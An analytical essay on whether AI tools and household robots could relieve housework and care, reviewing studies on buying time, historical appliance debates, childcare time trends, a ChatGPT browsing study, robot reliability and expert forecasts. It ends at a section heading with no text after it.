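If relief from chores makes people better off, people who pay for it should be happier. Ashley Whillans, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues tested this in 2017 by surveying more than 6,000 adults in the United States, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands. According to *New research*, a University of British Columbia news release, those who spent money to save time were more satisfied with their lives, even after the researchers accounted for income.

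The team then ran an experiment with sixty working adults in Vancouver. Each spent 40 Canadian dollars on a time-saving purchase one weekend and 40 on a material purchase on another. They were happier and less stressed after the time-saving purchase. According to *UX Happiness Insights*, a blog post about the study, positive mood averaged 4.00 after buying time and 3.71 after buying goods.

According to Harvard Magazine's *Cashing Out For Happiness*, the time-saving purchase was supposed to save one or two hours, so participants paid 20 to 40 dollars per hour saved. Their better mood suggests that they got more from escaping a chore than from spending the same money on things. However, the most popular choice was takeaway food, which saves an hour of cooking but is also a treat, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also measured mood shortly after a single purchase, which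 is weak evidence about owning a robot for five years.

*Alleviating time poverty among the working poor* (Whillans and West, 2022) describes a much larger trial among working mothers in Kibera, a poor district of Nairobi. The 1,070 women who completed it averaged about 40 hours a week of paid work and 41 of unpaid work. For three weeks, one group received vouchers for cooking or cleaning services, which the researchers expected to save them three to seven hours a week. A second group got cash of the same value, and a third got nothing.

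The vouchers reduced housework. On a scale from −3 (decreased a lot) to 3 (increased a lot), women with vouchers rated the change in their unpaid work at −2.27, compared with −0.67 for women who got cash. But well-being improved in all three groups, including the women who got nothing, and by the end of the trial the groups were about equally happy, stressed and prone to conflict with their partners. The well-being results were about 40 times more likely if the vouchers and cash had made no difference than if they had.

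The trial was short, and the pandemic stopped it before the researchers had as many participants as they wanted. Even so, it seriously challenges the idea that saving people time reliably makes them happier. A woman earning one or two dollars a day may be too short of money for a few free hours to change much. But giving women cash also helped no more than giving them nothing, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation.

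Wealth may still matter. In a later experiment, 200 people in seven countries each received $10,000 and rated how happy their purchases made them. UBC's *Money buys happiness in different ways depending on where you live* reports that time-saving services such as house cleaning increased happiness more in richer countries. Participants in Kenya and Indonesia gained more happiness from meeting basic needs and becoming financially secure.

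Among Americans with little money to spare, the link between buying time and happiness is weak. In *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age*, Lok and Dunn (2022) analyzed a survey of 15,545 people who had applied for a loan from a financial company, 89% of whom lived paycheck to paycheck. Those who bought time were slightly happier, by a tenth of a standard deviation, but the link wasn't statistically significant within any single income bracket. Giving to charity in the past month was associated with a difference in happiness about twice as large. Neither comparison shows cause and effect.

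The value of saved time also depends on how people use it. Simply Psychology's *Buying (quality) time predicts relationship satisfaction* summarizes seven studies from 2025 by Whillans and two colleagues, one of which followed more than 33,000 people in Britain over eleven years. Couples who paid to save time were more satisfied with their relationships, especially if they spent that time together, though the effects were generally small. A robot that saves ten minutes here and there may therefore be worth less than one that frees both partners for the same two hours on a Saturday.

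Many people don't buy time even when they can easily afford it. Almost half of 850 millionaires in the 2017 research spent nothing on getting others to do tasks they disliked. When the researchers asked 98 working adults what they would do with an unexpected $40, only 2% said they would use it to save time. Perhaps people undervalue services that save them time, as Whillans and West suggest. They may also have good reasons that a mood survey doesn't measure, such as not wanting a stranger in the house or not trusting anyone else to do the job properly. A household robot would avoid the need for a stranger, but people might trust it even less to do the job properly.

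### Income, satisfaction and meaning

AI could also raise welfare at home by making families richer, even if nobody does less housework. Stevenson sets out the evidence that this would make people more satisfied with their lives. Across countries, average life satisfaction in 2019–2021 rose with the logarithm of GDP per person, with a correlation of about 0.8. Within each of the 25 largest countries, richer people were also more satisfied than poorer ones, by similar amounts. If S is life satisfaction and y is income, the relationship is roughly:

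S = a + k ln(y)

where a and k are constants. Each doubling of income then adds the same amount to satisfaction. Going from $30,000 to $60,000 a year helps as much as going from $150,000 to $300,000, and a tenfold rise is worth about 3.3 doublings. An extra dollar matters less the richer you are, so a laundry robot's $30 a week is five times as heavy a burden for a family on $30,000 as for one on $150,000. The dollar figures for G therefore understate how much the price of a machine matters to poor households.

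Stevenson finds no income beyond which more money stops helping, but she doesn't rule one out. The link she finds between income and happiness also holds only if other things stay equal, and in the United States they haven't. The share of Americans who say they are "not too happy" has grown since the early 1990s despite rising incomes. She attributes this partly to gains going mainly to the rich, and also points to growing loneliness. The average time Americans spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, and most of the fall came before the pandemic. We also can't learn much from today's economies about the effects of incomes several times higher than any country has had.

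When Gallup polled people in 132 countries, those in poor countries were more likely to say their lives had "an important purpose or meaning". The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this difference disappeared when they accounted for religious belief. People in richer countries were also not much more likely to have felt proud of something they did the day before, or to have done something interesting.

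In 2024, Japan's government began asking people to rate their *ikigai*, or sense of what makes life worth living, from 0 to 10. Richer people reported somewhat more of it, but income was much less closely linked to ikigai than to life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in community life mattered far more than income. Stevenson concludes that people can't rely on higher income to protect them from a loss of meaning, and she names caregiver and parent among the roles that could provide meaning.

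The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than it looks, because a yes-or-no question about purpose may mean different things in different languages, and rich and poor countries differ in much besides income. The Japanese results may not hold elsewhere, and people with a strong sense of purpose may simply volunteer more. None of these surveys measures how caring for a relative affects a person's sense of meaning. For that, Stevenson relies mainly on history, arguing that women built meaningful lives through their children, relatives, neighbors and congregations when law and custom kept them out of most paid work.

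### Whether relief would take meaning away

Someone could object that machines would take away work that gives people's lives meaning. The surveys of carers partly support this, since the average carer expected to be less happy after giving up the work. A mother who has organized her life around a disabled son for twenty years might not know what to do with herself if a robot looked after him.

But many people provide care only because nobody else will, often while exhausted. A fifth of the carers in the hip-fracture study expected to be happier if someone took over. Even those who value caring may value only some of it. Holding her father's hand when he wakes confused at night can mean a great deal to a daughter. She may get nothing from changing his sheets except the knowledge that he is dry, and she would still have that if a machine changed them.

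Retirement from paid work is a partial comparison. Stevenson cites research finding that lower-income workers feel a greater sense of purpose after they retire, even though people often regard work as one of the main sources of meaning. Giving up a tiring job seems to leave them more room for whatever they care about. But retired workers usually keep an income, and they don't have to wonder whether someone else is doing the job kindly, as someone who hands over care might.

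The objection is strongest against machines that replace the carer completely, and much weaker against those that take over only the worst hours. A family that can refuse the machine, or switch it off on nights when they want to provide the care themselves, avoids much of the exhaustion while keeping most of the meaning they find in caring. They could lose that choice if, for example, an insurer paid for a robot and stopped paying for a human aide, or an employer no longer gave time off to someone with a machine at home.

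## What earlier household machines did to people's time

A household machine relieves people only if more housework doesn't take up the time it saves. Between about 1920 and 1960, most American homes acquired a gas or electric stove, a refrigerator, a vacuum cleaner and a washing machine. Those decades should be a good test of whether such machines reduce work at home, but researchers have disagreed about the result for fifty years.

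### The argument that appliances saved little time

In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek published a study in Scientific American of time diaries spanning half a century. The earliest were week-long diaries that homemakers kept for the US Department of Agriculture between 1924 and 1932. Daminger recounts in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* that Vanek found women with jobs did less housework than earlier generations. But full-time housewives seemed to be doing about as much as ever.

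In her 1983 book *More Work for Mother*, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan tried to explain why household machines had not reduced housewives' hours of work. She makes a similar case more briefly in "Less Work For Mother?", an article in *Invention & Technology*. By her account, the average American housewife did 50 to 60 hours of unpaid work a week both in the early twentieth century and around 1980. Women with full-time jobs did about 35.

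Part of Cowan's explanation is that other people stopped sharing the work. The number of servants per thousand American households fell from about 91 in 1910 to 58 in 1920. General Electric advertised its vacuum cleaner in 1918 as better than a maid, because it didn't quit, get drunk or demand higher wages. Electric washing machines then put laundresses and commercial laundries out of business. Once families had cars, the grocer, the baker and the doctor stopped coming to the door, and housewives drove to them instead. One researcher estimated in 1974 that women spent about one working day each week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s.

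A housewife's diary can show more work even when a machine has saved time overall. Suppose a maid used to spend four hours cleaning the rugs, and her employer now does it in two with a vacuum cleaner. The rugs take half as much labor, but the employer has two more hours of housework. She has also stopped paying a maid, which her diary doesn't record.

Standards of cleanliness also rose. Families that had beaten their rugs twice a year began to vacuum them every week. Housewives changed both sheets each week instead of moving the top one to the bottom, and teenagers put on clean underwear every day instead of every weekend. By the 1980s, Cowan writes, the average housewife washed about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. Time spent on laundry rose slightly, from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964.

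Cowan credits the machines with removing much of the physical drudgery of housework, which let a woman hold a job and run a house without ruining her health. She also gives medicine a large role. Before vaccines and antibiotics, a child with measles might spend a month in bed and one with pneumonia six months, usually with the mother as nurse. Medicine saved this time by preventing or shortening the illness, while no appliance made nursing a sick child any quicker.

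### The argument that appliances freed women for paid work

Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005) argue in *Engines of Liberation* that household technology was a major reason why married women took paid jobs. They report that in 1890 only 24% of American houses had running water, and the average household carried about 9,000 gallons of water and seven tons of coal a year. Using estimates by the economic historian Stanley Lebergott, they put the time an average household spent on cooking, laundry and cleaning at 58 hours a week in 1900 and 18 in 1975.

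In 1945–46 a US rural electrification agency supervised a rare direct test of how much time the machines saved, in which 12 farm wives did laundry with and without electrical equipment. Without the equipment, one of them, Mrs. Verett, took about four hours to wash a 38-pound load and four and a half to iron it. With an electric washer, dryer and iron and a supply of hot water, she took 41 minutes to wash it and an hour and three quarters to iron it. Her total time fell by 71%, and the distance she walked fell from about 6,300 feet to under 700. But the test compared equal loads, so it couldn't show whether she would wash more clothes once laundry became easier.

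In the economic model that Greenwood and colleagues built, a household combines appliances (d) with hours of housework (h) to produce home goods (n), such as meals and clean clothes:

n = min(d, ζh)

In the model, electric appliances raise the output of an hour of housework (ζ) so much that a household gets more housework done in fewer hours. Appliance prices fall over time, richer families buy first, and each couple decides whether the wife will take a job.

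When the model included both the historical fall in appliance prices and the narrowing pay gap between women and men, the share of women in paid work rose by 51 percentage points. Cheaper appliances alone produced 28 of those points, and the narrower pay gap alone produced 10. The remaining 13 came from combining the two, because women respond more to better pay when housework takes up less of the day.

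The main version of the model can't settle the dispute with Cowan because it assumes that appliances save time. Housework takes a fixed number of hours, which is lower for a family that buys the appliances, so the family can't use up the saving by washing more. The model does show that a large saving of time could have moved many women into jobs. In another version, households can vary both their appliances and their hours of housework, and appliances still account for slightly more than half of the historical rise in women's employment.

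Ideas for India's *Fruits of liberation* explains that other researchers credit the rise in women's employment to changing social norms and changes in the nature of jobs. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a woman with a wage has the money and a good reason to buy a washing machine. Cowan thinks most women took jobs because they needed the income, and that appliances made it bearable to do both paid work and housework.

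### How far women's housework fell

*Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (Ramey, 2009) links old diary studies of particular groups to modern surveys. Ramey estimates that the time women of prime working age spent on home production fell by about 6 hours a week from 1900 to 1965 and by another 12 from 1965 to 2005. Men's time rose by 13 hours a week over the whole period.

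*Measuring Trends in Leisure* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2006) used five American diary surveys from 1965 to 2003, covering people aged 21 to 65 who hadn't retired. It left out childcare and adjusted for changes in age, education and whether people had children. Women's unpaid work fell by 11.1 hours a week and men's rose by 3.7. Almost all of the fall was in core housework such as cooking, cleaning and laundry.

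Gershuny and Harms (2016) re-examined Vanek's evidence in *Housework now takes much less time*. Vanek had worked from published tables, but researchers have since recovered many of the original diaries from the US National Archives. Gershuny and Harms compared these with later diaries, covering 85 years of rural women's time, and concluded that Vanek was wrong.

| Estimate | Whose time and what work | Period | Weekly hours |
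|---|---|---|---|
| Cowan | Full-time housewives, all unpaid work | Early 1900s to about 1980 | 50–60 throughout |
| Lebergott, used by Greenwood and colleagues | Average household; cooking, laundry and cleaning | 1900–1975 | From 58 to 18 |
| Ramey | Prime-age women, home production | 1900–1965 | Down 6 |
| Ramey | Prime-age women, home production | 1965–2005 | Down 12 |
| Aguiar and Hurst | Women aged 21–65, unpaid work without childcare | 1965–2003 | Down 11 |

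Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different people, either housewives alone or all women. The average for all women falls when housewives take jobs and do less housework, even if the average within each group stays the same. The share of married American women in the labor force rose from about 25% in 1950 to 50% in 1980. If housewives did 55 hours of housework a week and women with jobs did 35, that rise alone would cut the average from 50 hours to 45.

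Lebergott's figures cover only cooking, laundry and cleaning, so they miss the driving and shopping that Cowan thinks replaced other chores. They probably also exaggerate the fall in housework. Greenwood and colleagues mention a 1976 survey in which wives without jobs did 34 hours of housework a week and wives with jobs about 20, which is hard to reconcile with Lebergott's average of 18 hours for a whole household in 1975.

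Ramey also finds that home production per person, averaged over the entire population, rose slightly over the century. But children do little housework and make up a smaller share of the population than they used to. As Aguiar and Hurst point out, this raises the average even if no adult does more. Men's hours did rise, however, so some of women's relief may have come from men doing more.

The time women spent on housework clearly fell, but appliances alone don't explain the timing. About half of American households had access to an electric washing machine by 1941, and 70% had a vacuum cleaner by 1960. But Ramey estimates that two thirds of the fall came after 1965. Dryers, dishwashers and microwaves spread later, and families became smaller. More women also had jobs, and in Becker's model an hour of housework costs more when it could earn a wage. Appliances probably made it possible to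 do less housework, and many women did less only when they had a pressing use for the time.

Women often spent the freed time on paid work. According to Aguiar and Hurst, women's paid and unpaid work together fell by 7.7 hours a week between 1965 and 2003, so roughly a third of the 11.1 hours freed went into jobs. The share is much larger over a longer period. Economist Writing Every Day's *Women Have Always Worked More Than Men* reports that women's weekly work at home fell by almost 22 hours between 1900 and 2023, while their total work fell by only about 4.

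### Rebound

Rebound is the part of a time saving that people use up by raising their standards or doing more of the same work. Suppose a family washes two loads of laundry a week, each taking four hours, and a machine cuts the time per load to one hour. If the family still washed two loads, it would save six of its eight hours. If it washes six loads instead, it spends six hours and saves only two. The rebound is four of the six hours it could have saved, or two thirds.

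More generally, if a machine cuts the time per load by a share s and the number of loads rises k times, then:

rebound = (k − 1)(1 − s) ÷ s

With s = 0.75 and k = 3, this again gives two thirds. If the family washes four times as many loads, the whole saving disappears, and beyond that it spends more time on laundry than before it bought the machine.

Cowan's laundry figures suggest that this happened, since weekly hours rose slightly between 1925 and 1964. But some of the extra washing was laundry that families had previously paid someone else to do, rather than rebound. The rebound also seems to have had a limit, since people eventually have enough clean clothes. In the 2025 diaries, American women spent an average of 16 minutes a day on laundry, or just under two hours a week, which is less than a third of the 1964 figure. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 average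 includes women with jobs and women living alone, while Cowan's figure is for housewives.

Rebound has benefits too. The family in the example has three times as many clean clothes as well as two free hours. If the person who does the washing also decides how much to wash, the extra loads are presumably worth the time. This is less certain when she does the work and her husband and teenagers get the clean shirts. It is also less certain when everyone's standards rise. Once everyone at the office wears a fresh shirt every day, a shirt on its second day looks dirty, and each family has to wash more to look as respectable as before.

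The size of the rebound depends on how much more of something people want when it takes less time. People don't file more tax returns when filing gets easier, but most parents could always find something more to do for a child.

### Why parents' time with children rose

Diaries from 1965 to 2012 show that women's time on housework fell steeply, while both mothers and fathers spent more time caring for children, according to The Society Pages, a sociology website.

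The size of the increase in childcare time is uncertain. Aguiar and Hurst found that employed women's average childcare time hardly changed between 1965 and 1993, although the share who had a child fell from 46% to about 38%. If only mothers did the childcare, employed mothers spent on average about a fifth more time on it in 1993 than in 1965. The average for all employed women then rose by 2.6 hours a week between 1993 and 2003.

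Aguiar and Hurst suspect that much of this jump comes from a change in the survey. The 2003 interviewers put special effort into measuring time with children, so they may have recorded as childcare some activities that earlier surveys put under other headings. Aguiar and Hurst checked this against diaries of children's days from 1997 and 2002, which showed parents' active time with children rising by no more than half an hour a week.

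In *The Rug Rat Race* (2010), the economists Garey Ramey and Valerie Ramey argue that the increase in time spent on childcare since the mid-1990s was real and was largest among college-educated parents. This is puzzling because those parents' wages were rising, so each hour with a child meant more lost earnings. A change in the survey could exaggerate the overall rise, but it would explain the difference between educated and less-educated parents only if it affected the two groups' answers differently.

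Ramey and Ramey attribute the rise in childcare time to competition for college places. As more young people applied to selective colleges, educated parents spent more time preparing their children. They point to Canada, where admission is less competitive and childcare time among educated parents didn't rise in the same way. The kinds of care that increased fit the theory less well. Of the extra 2.6 hours that Aguiar and Hurst found among employed women, 1.7 went on basic care and only 0.5 on activities such as reading, homework and school meetings. More-educated parents also spend more time on childcare in all 14 countries that Guryan and colleagues studied, and it seems unlikely that college admissions are fiercely competitive in all of them.

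Worries about safety are another possible explanation. A parent who no longer lets a child walk to school or play outside alone has to go along. This would add travel and supervision more than reading, but a diary doesn't record why a parent went to the park, so there is little evidence for it.

Parents may also enjoy time with their children and want more of it as they become richer and have fewer chores. This fits the fact that educated parents do less housework and more childcare, though Ramey and Ramey found little support for rising income as the cause when they tested it. All three motives probably play some part, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

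The mix of motives affects what AI could do for parents. If they are competing for a fixed number of college places, they may spend an hour saved on homework help on violin practice instead, and no more children will get in. If they are worried about traffic, a trustworthy way of getting a child to school could free a good deal of time. Parents who enjoy being with their children would gain most from a machine that did the laundry.

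### ChatGPT and chores on the home computer

Daminger expects AI tools to attract slogans like those that once sold appliances, such as "Plan without pain." There is already some evidence of how such tools affect people's time. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied web browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The data came from Comscore, which gives households free software and similar rewards for letting it record the sites they visit. Of the 42,886 households in the main analysis, 16.3% had used ChatGPT on a home computer by the end of 2024, with higher rates among younger and richer households.

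Simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because someone who has just lost a job may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, without one causing the other. The researchers therefore used an instrument, something that makes a household more likely to adopt ChatGPT but should not affect its later browsing in any other way. Their instrument was the household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

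The researchers used a language model to list five main activities for each of about 160,000 websites and estimate how many of the five ChatGPT could help with or replace. Wikipedia scored five and Facebook scored zero. A household's exposure to ChatGPT was the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites scoring four or five. The researchers then compared households in the same city with similar incomes and ages, and measured how their browsing changed between 2022 and 2024. They also used the language model to sort sites into productive ones, such as those for shopping, education and job searches, and leisure ones, such as games and social media.

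By their estimates, adopting ChatGPT left time on productive sites unchanged, even counting time on ChatGPT itself. Leisure browsing rose to about 4.5 times its previous level, and total browsing to about 3.5 times. People seemed to use ChatGPT mainly for productive tasks. In the half hours when they used it, they spent 80% of their browsing time on productive sites, 25 percentage points more than similar households that never used it.

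Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made online chores faster and that people spent the time they saved on leisure. But if productive browsing took as long as before, the time for extra leisure must have come from activities away from the home computer, perhaps phone use, television, sleep or housework. Comscore's data cover none of these.

Their estimate of the efficiency gain rests on a less direct argument. When people spend more time online for other reasons, such as rainy weather, both kinds of browsing usually increase. For each 1% rise in total browsing, productive browsing rises by 0.931% and leisure browsing by 1.374%. The growth in leisure browsing among adopters was 1.512 in natural logarithms, so productive browsing should have grown by about two thirds as much. It grew by only 0.011. The researchers attribute the gap to greater efficiency:

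(0.931 ÷ 1.374) × 1.512 − 0.011 ≈ 1.0135

Converted from logarithms, this is a gain of about 176%. The estimate is lower if ChatGPT also made leisure browsing somewhat more efficient, and the researchers' preferred range is 76% to 176%. Across all the assumptions they tried, the estimates range from 1% to 176%.

These percentages are hard to interpret because they are "scaled" gains. If δ is the actual gain in efficiency and η measures how readily people do more of a task when it gets faster, then:

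scaled gain = (1 + δ)^(1 − η) − 1

The calculation that gives 76% uses an η of about 0.84. Solving for δ then implies that productive browsing became roughly 32 times as efficient, so an hour's task would take about two minutes. That is plausible for looking up how to fix a leaking tap, but not as an average across tasks from shopping to schoolwork.

The method may also magnify small errors. Households with an exposure one standard deviation higher were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to use ChatGPT, and their leisure browsing grew by about 4% more. If ChatGPT caused the whole 4%, the few extra adopters must have increased their leisure browsing enormously. If even part of it had another cause, the estimate would be far too high. For example, many of the most exposed sites are for schoolwork, and students who finished school after 2021 might have moved on to games anyway. Households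 with high and low exposure had similar trends in the year before ChatGPT's release, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The study is reasonable evidence that people use AI for chores and don't respond by spending more time on them, but much weaker evidence of how many hours they save.

### What online chores can show about care

People seem to value help with online chores. In the survey behind *LifeVal*, about 3,800 Americans estimated what they would have paid during 2025 for a perfect digital assistant that could do no physical work. Their answers imply a national total of $1.7 trillion a year across 148 kinds of activity, including finding childcare and managing money. However, respondents valued each activity separately, so they might pay much less for all of them together.

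Online chores suit machines unusually well. An insurance claim, for example, is finished once the insurer accepts it, and nobody minds whether a person or a machine filled in the form. The ChatGPT study therefore can't show whether a child or an old man would accept a machine's help. It also can't show whether parents who saved time online spent any of it with their children, because it measures only on-screen leisure.

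Parents may even have had some of that leisure while supervising their children, in which case their evenings were more pleasant but they were no freer to leave the house.

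## Which household and care tasks machines can do

Household and care tasks make very different demands on a machine. Planning and paperwork, such as calling the pharmacy, need only information and access to the right accounts. Scrubbing the bath and other physical housework need a robot with hands, though a mistake rarely does more damage than breaking a plate. Hands-on care, such as lifting an elderly man out of the bath, needs a robot that can touch a person safely. Supervision, such as staying within earshot of him afterwards, may look like hours of doing nothing, but whoever does it has to notice trouble and deal with it.

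In late 2026, AI can do much of the paperwork. Robots clean floors in many homes and can do a wider range of chores in demonstrations. People still do nearly all the hands-on care and remain responsible for supervision, even when a device helps them watch.

### Planning and paperwork

The best evidence on household paperwork comes from *LifeVal*, OpenAI's benchmark of everyday digital tasks. The people who wrote its 169 tasks had done each one several times in their own lives and had lived with the results for over a year. Each task comes with personal files, past ChatGPT conversations and a marking scheme. The AI has to give advice and also act on simulated websites and accounts, for example by filling in a form.

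OpenAI tested five of its own models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, and performance has improved since GPT-5.2. Human graders gave GPT-5.5, one of the middle models, an average of 84% of the available points on a sample of 30 tasks. A high score doesn't guarantee a usable result, since an insurer may reject a mostly correct claim if the policy number is wrong.

The AI often missed personal details in old conversations. It met 33% of the marking criteria that depended on facts found only there. It met 56% of the criteria that depended on facts supplied with the task, but only 42% when the researchers moved those facts into past conversations. A family's assistant would need many such details, for example which antibiotic gave a child a rash.

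GPT-6 Astra more often left a required action undone or reported that it couldn't find or verify something. Households are usually better off with an assistant that reports a problem than with one that makes a confident mistake, but someone still has to finish the task.

These weaknesses may not last, because agents have improved quickly at using computers. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, early agents succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 72% for people. *LifeVal* cites a score of 75% for GPT-5.4 on a revised version of the test.

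In the survey behind the benchmark, people would have paid an average of about $1,810 a year for a perfect digital assistant's help with household activities and services, $1,290 for help with caring for others, and $270 for help with shopping. These averages include only the 1,826 of 3,837 respondents who passed every comprehension and attention check.

### Robots that do housework

*The future of unpaid work* (Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues, 2023) reports that companies sold 18.6 million household robots in 2019, compared with about 373,000 industrial ones. Most were vacuum cleaners and floor mops, which do only one job. People still have to wash the dishes, do the laundry and pick up toys from the floor.

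Hubei Giga World Robot, a company in Wuhan, wants to sell a robot that can do most of the other chores. It planned to send 100 humanoid robots to ordinary households for a free trial starting in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (People's Daily, 2026). In the company's promotional video, the robot makes a bed, stir-fries tomatoes and eggs, loads a washing machine, cleans a toilet and folds clothes.

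A promotional video is weak evidence that a robot can do housework, because viewers can't tell how many attempts each task took. A trial in 100 different homes is a much better test. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) explains why homes are harder for robots than factories. A factory has fixed routes, predictable lighting and repetitive tasks. At home, people move the chairs, pets wander, and a cup may be in the kitchen one day and the bedroom the next.

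The gap between factory and home also limits what we can infer from other recent results. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a new model for controlling robots. In a proof of concept, a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a model that wasn't built specifically for robots, but a family couldn't rely on it.

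In the Wuhan company's own survey, people considered 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $7,400 to $14,800) an acceptable price for a robot. If a robot at that price lasted five years without repairs, it would cost $28 to $57 a week. If it saved two adults a combined hour a day, each hour saved would cost $4 to $8, well below the roughly $17 an hour that American childcare workers and home aides earn. But a robot that can do the work may cost more than people in the survey would accept. Repairs and time spent correcting its mistakes would also raise the cost of each hour saved.

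More than 2,000 people had messaged the company by June, many hoping to join the trial. One, a working woman exhausted from looking after two children and elderly parents, wanted the robot so that she could spend more time with her children.

### Reliability and the care of a body

If a robot attempts n tasks a day and succeeds at a share r of them, then on average:

days between failures = 1 ÷ (n × (1 − r))

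A robot that does 20 tasks a day with 99% success fails about once every five days. A grandfather might need lifting four times a day, in and out of bed and the bath.

| Success rate | Failed chore, at 20 a day | Failed lift, at 4 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | About every day | Every 6 days |
| 99% | Every 5 days | Every 25 days |
| 99.9% | Every 50 days | Every 8 months |
| 99.99% | Every 16 months | Every 7 years |

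Most families could tolerate a badly washed pan every five days, but not a robot that dropped the grandfather every 25 days, or even every eight months. A lift can also fail safely, if the robot senses a problem and lowers him back onto the bed, so the most important measure is how often he gets hurt.

Chores with many steps are also harder than they look. If making breakfast takes ten steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets the whole breakfast right only about 90% of the time, unless it can notice and fix its errors. The Wuhan company's head of research says that its robot keeps working until it finishes a task, even when someone deliberately disrupts it. This would help a great deal with laundry, but it would be a problem if the robot were washing a person who wanted it to stop.

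To be 95% confident that a robot lifting people fails in fewer than one lift in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 lifts without a failure. A hundred homes with four lifts a day would reach that number in 75 days. The Wuhan trial is about the right size, but none of the chores in the company's video involves touching a person.

People are also harder for a robot to handle than objects, because they move and react. A two-year-old may twist away from the washcloth, and an old man afraid of falling may grab the robot's arm. A robot that has learned to handle plates reliably therefore still lacks most of the skills it needs to bathe someone.

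### Supervision

Machines can already do part of the work of watching over old people. *If robots steal our jobs, will they also take out our trash?* (Hertog and Hollis, 2022) gives the example of a smart fridge that alerts a relative if an old person doesn't open it at the usual time in the morning. A device like this lets the relative keep watch from further away, but they still have to answer the alert and perhaps drive over.

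Before a parent could leave a child alone with a machine, the machine would have to be able to act on what it noticed, for example by pulling the child away from the stove. That would take most of the physical skills of hands-on care, and the judgment to know when to use them. Without such a machine, an emergency that comes up once a month can keep a parent at home every day, so supervision may be the last of the four kinds of work that families hand over completely.

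### What experts expected in 2021

For *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan to estimate how much of the time people spend on 17 household and care tasks AI could save. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and may then change their own. The survey ran from September 2020 to June 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The experts who gave the highest and lowest estimates for each task explained their reasons, and 57 of the 65 revised at least one answer after seeing the group's results.

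On average, the experts thought technology could take over 27% of the time spent on a task within five years and 39% within ten. The ten-year figure was 44% for housework and 28% for care.

| Share of time machines could save | In five years | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Using services | 37% | 52% |
| Washing dishes | 33% | 47% |
| Cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
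| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Taking a child out | 14% | 24% |
| Interacting with a child | 15% | 22% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |

The 39% is a simple average of the 17 tasks, so making and mending clothes counts as much as cooking. Applying the forecasts to the time people spend on each task is more useful. Americans averaged 64 minutes a day on preparing food, cleaning indoors and doing laundry in 2025. By the experts' figures, machines could save about 21 of those minutes within five years and 29 within ten. Adults living with a child under 6 spend nearly two hours a day on physical care, play, travel and reading, and by the ten-year forecasts machines would save them only about 25 minutes of that.

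Supervision hardly features in these forecasts. The task list has no separate entry for it, although it takes more of parents' time than active care does.

The low figures for childcare also partly reflect non-technical concerns. Lehdonvirta and colleagues told the experts to consider only what technology could do, but most of the experts' written explanations for why care would be hard to automate were about other things, such as privacy, effects on a child's development, and whether society would accept handing children over to machines. One expert called a task "the very last thing society will ever accept" from an automated service. The experts might have given higher figures if they had followed the instructions strictly.

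The experts' estimates also varied widely, from the most pessimistic, who thought machines could save an average of 9% of the time within ten years, to the most optimistic, who thought 72%. Experts in corporate research and start-ups, who build such products, gave lower estimates (35%) than academics (40%) or people on the business side (42%). British men's estimates averaged 46% and Japanese men's 35%. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that many of the Japanese men had done little housework themselves and saw little demand for expensive machines to do it. The experts were few and not randomly chosen, so these differences may not hold more widely.

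### Whether the five-year forecasts came true

The five-year forecasts were for 2026, according to Nihon University's *Data and Methods*, which documents the project's data. They are hard to check because the experts estimated what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them. There is no agreed test for whether a machine could save 32% of cooking time.

The forecasts for desk work look about right or too low. An AI agent can now plan a week's meals and fill an online basket, though someone still has to put the food away. This could plausibly save 45% of the time spent on grocery shopping. Chatbots can also explain homework in a way that no product could in 2021, but that doesn't mean a child will learn well from one.

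The forecasts for cooking, cleaning and laundry may describe what the best robots can do in a demonstration, but not what most families can buy and rely on. The 12% forecast for physical childcare was low but still looks too high. The experts seem to have been right that shopping and services would be easier to automate than childcare, but to have underestimated how much faster software would advance than robots.

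Whether people use these machines is a separate question. Time diaries are the natural place to look for an answer, but comparing the British figures from 2014–15 and 2023 can't show whether machines saved any time, because the two sets cover different people and days. In the 2014–15 diaries that Hertog and colleagues used, women did 290 minutes of unpaid work on a weekday and men 141. Those figures are for people aged 20 to 59 and include tasks people did while mainly doing something else. The Office for National Statistics found 217 minutes for women and 163 for men in autumn 2023, but its figures also cover weekends and adults of other ages. The apparent fall of more than an hour for women, and the rise for men, may reflect these differences.

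The American diaries also don't show who or what did the work that people no longer do. Hertog and colleagues report that time spent on housework in Britain and Japan had fallen only slightly since the 1980s, so a saving of a quarter within five years would have been a sharp break from the past, and the diaries so far show no sign of one.

Even proven machines can take decades to spread. Only 25% of Japanese households had a dishwasher in 2014, and 41% of British households had one in 2011, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues. They suggest that smaller homes and women's lower pay help explain why fewer Japanese families bought such appliances.

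### Forecasts borrowed from paid jobs

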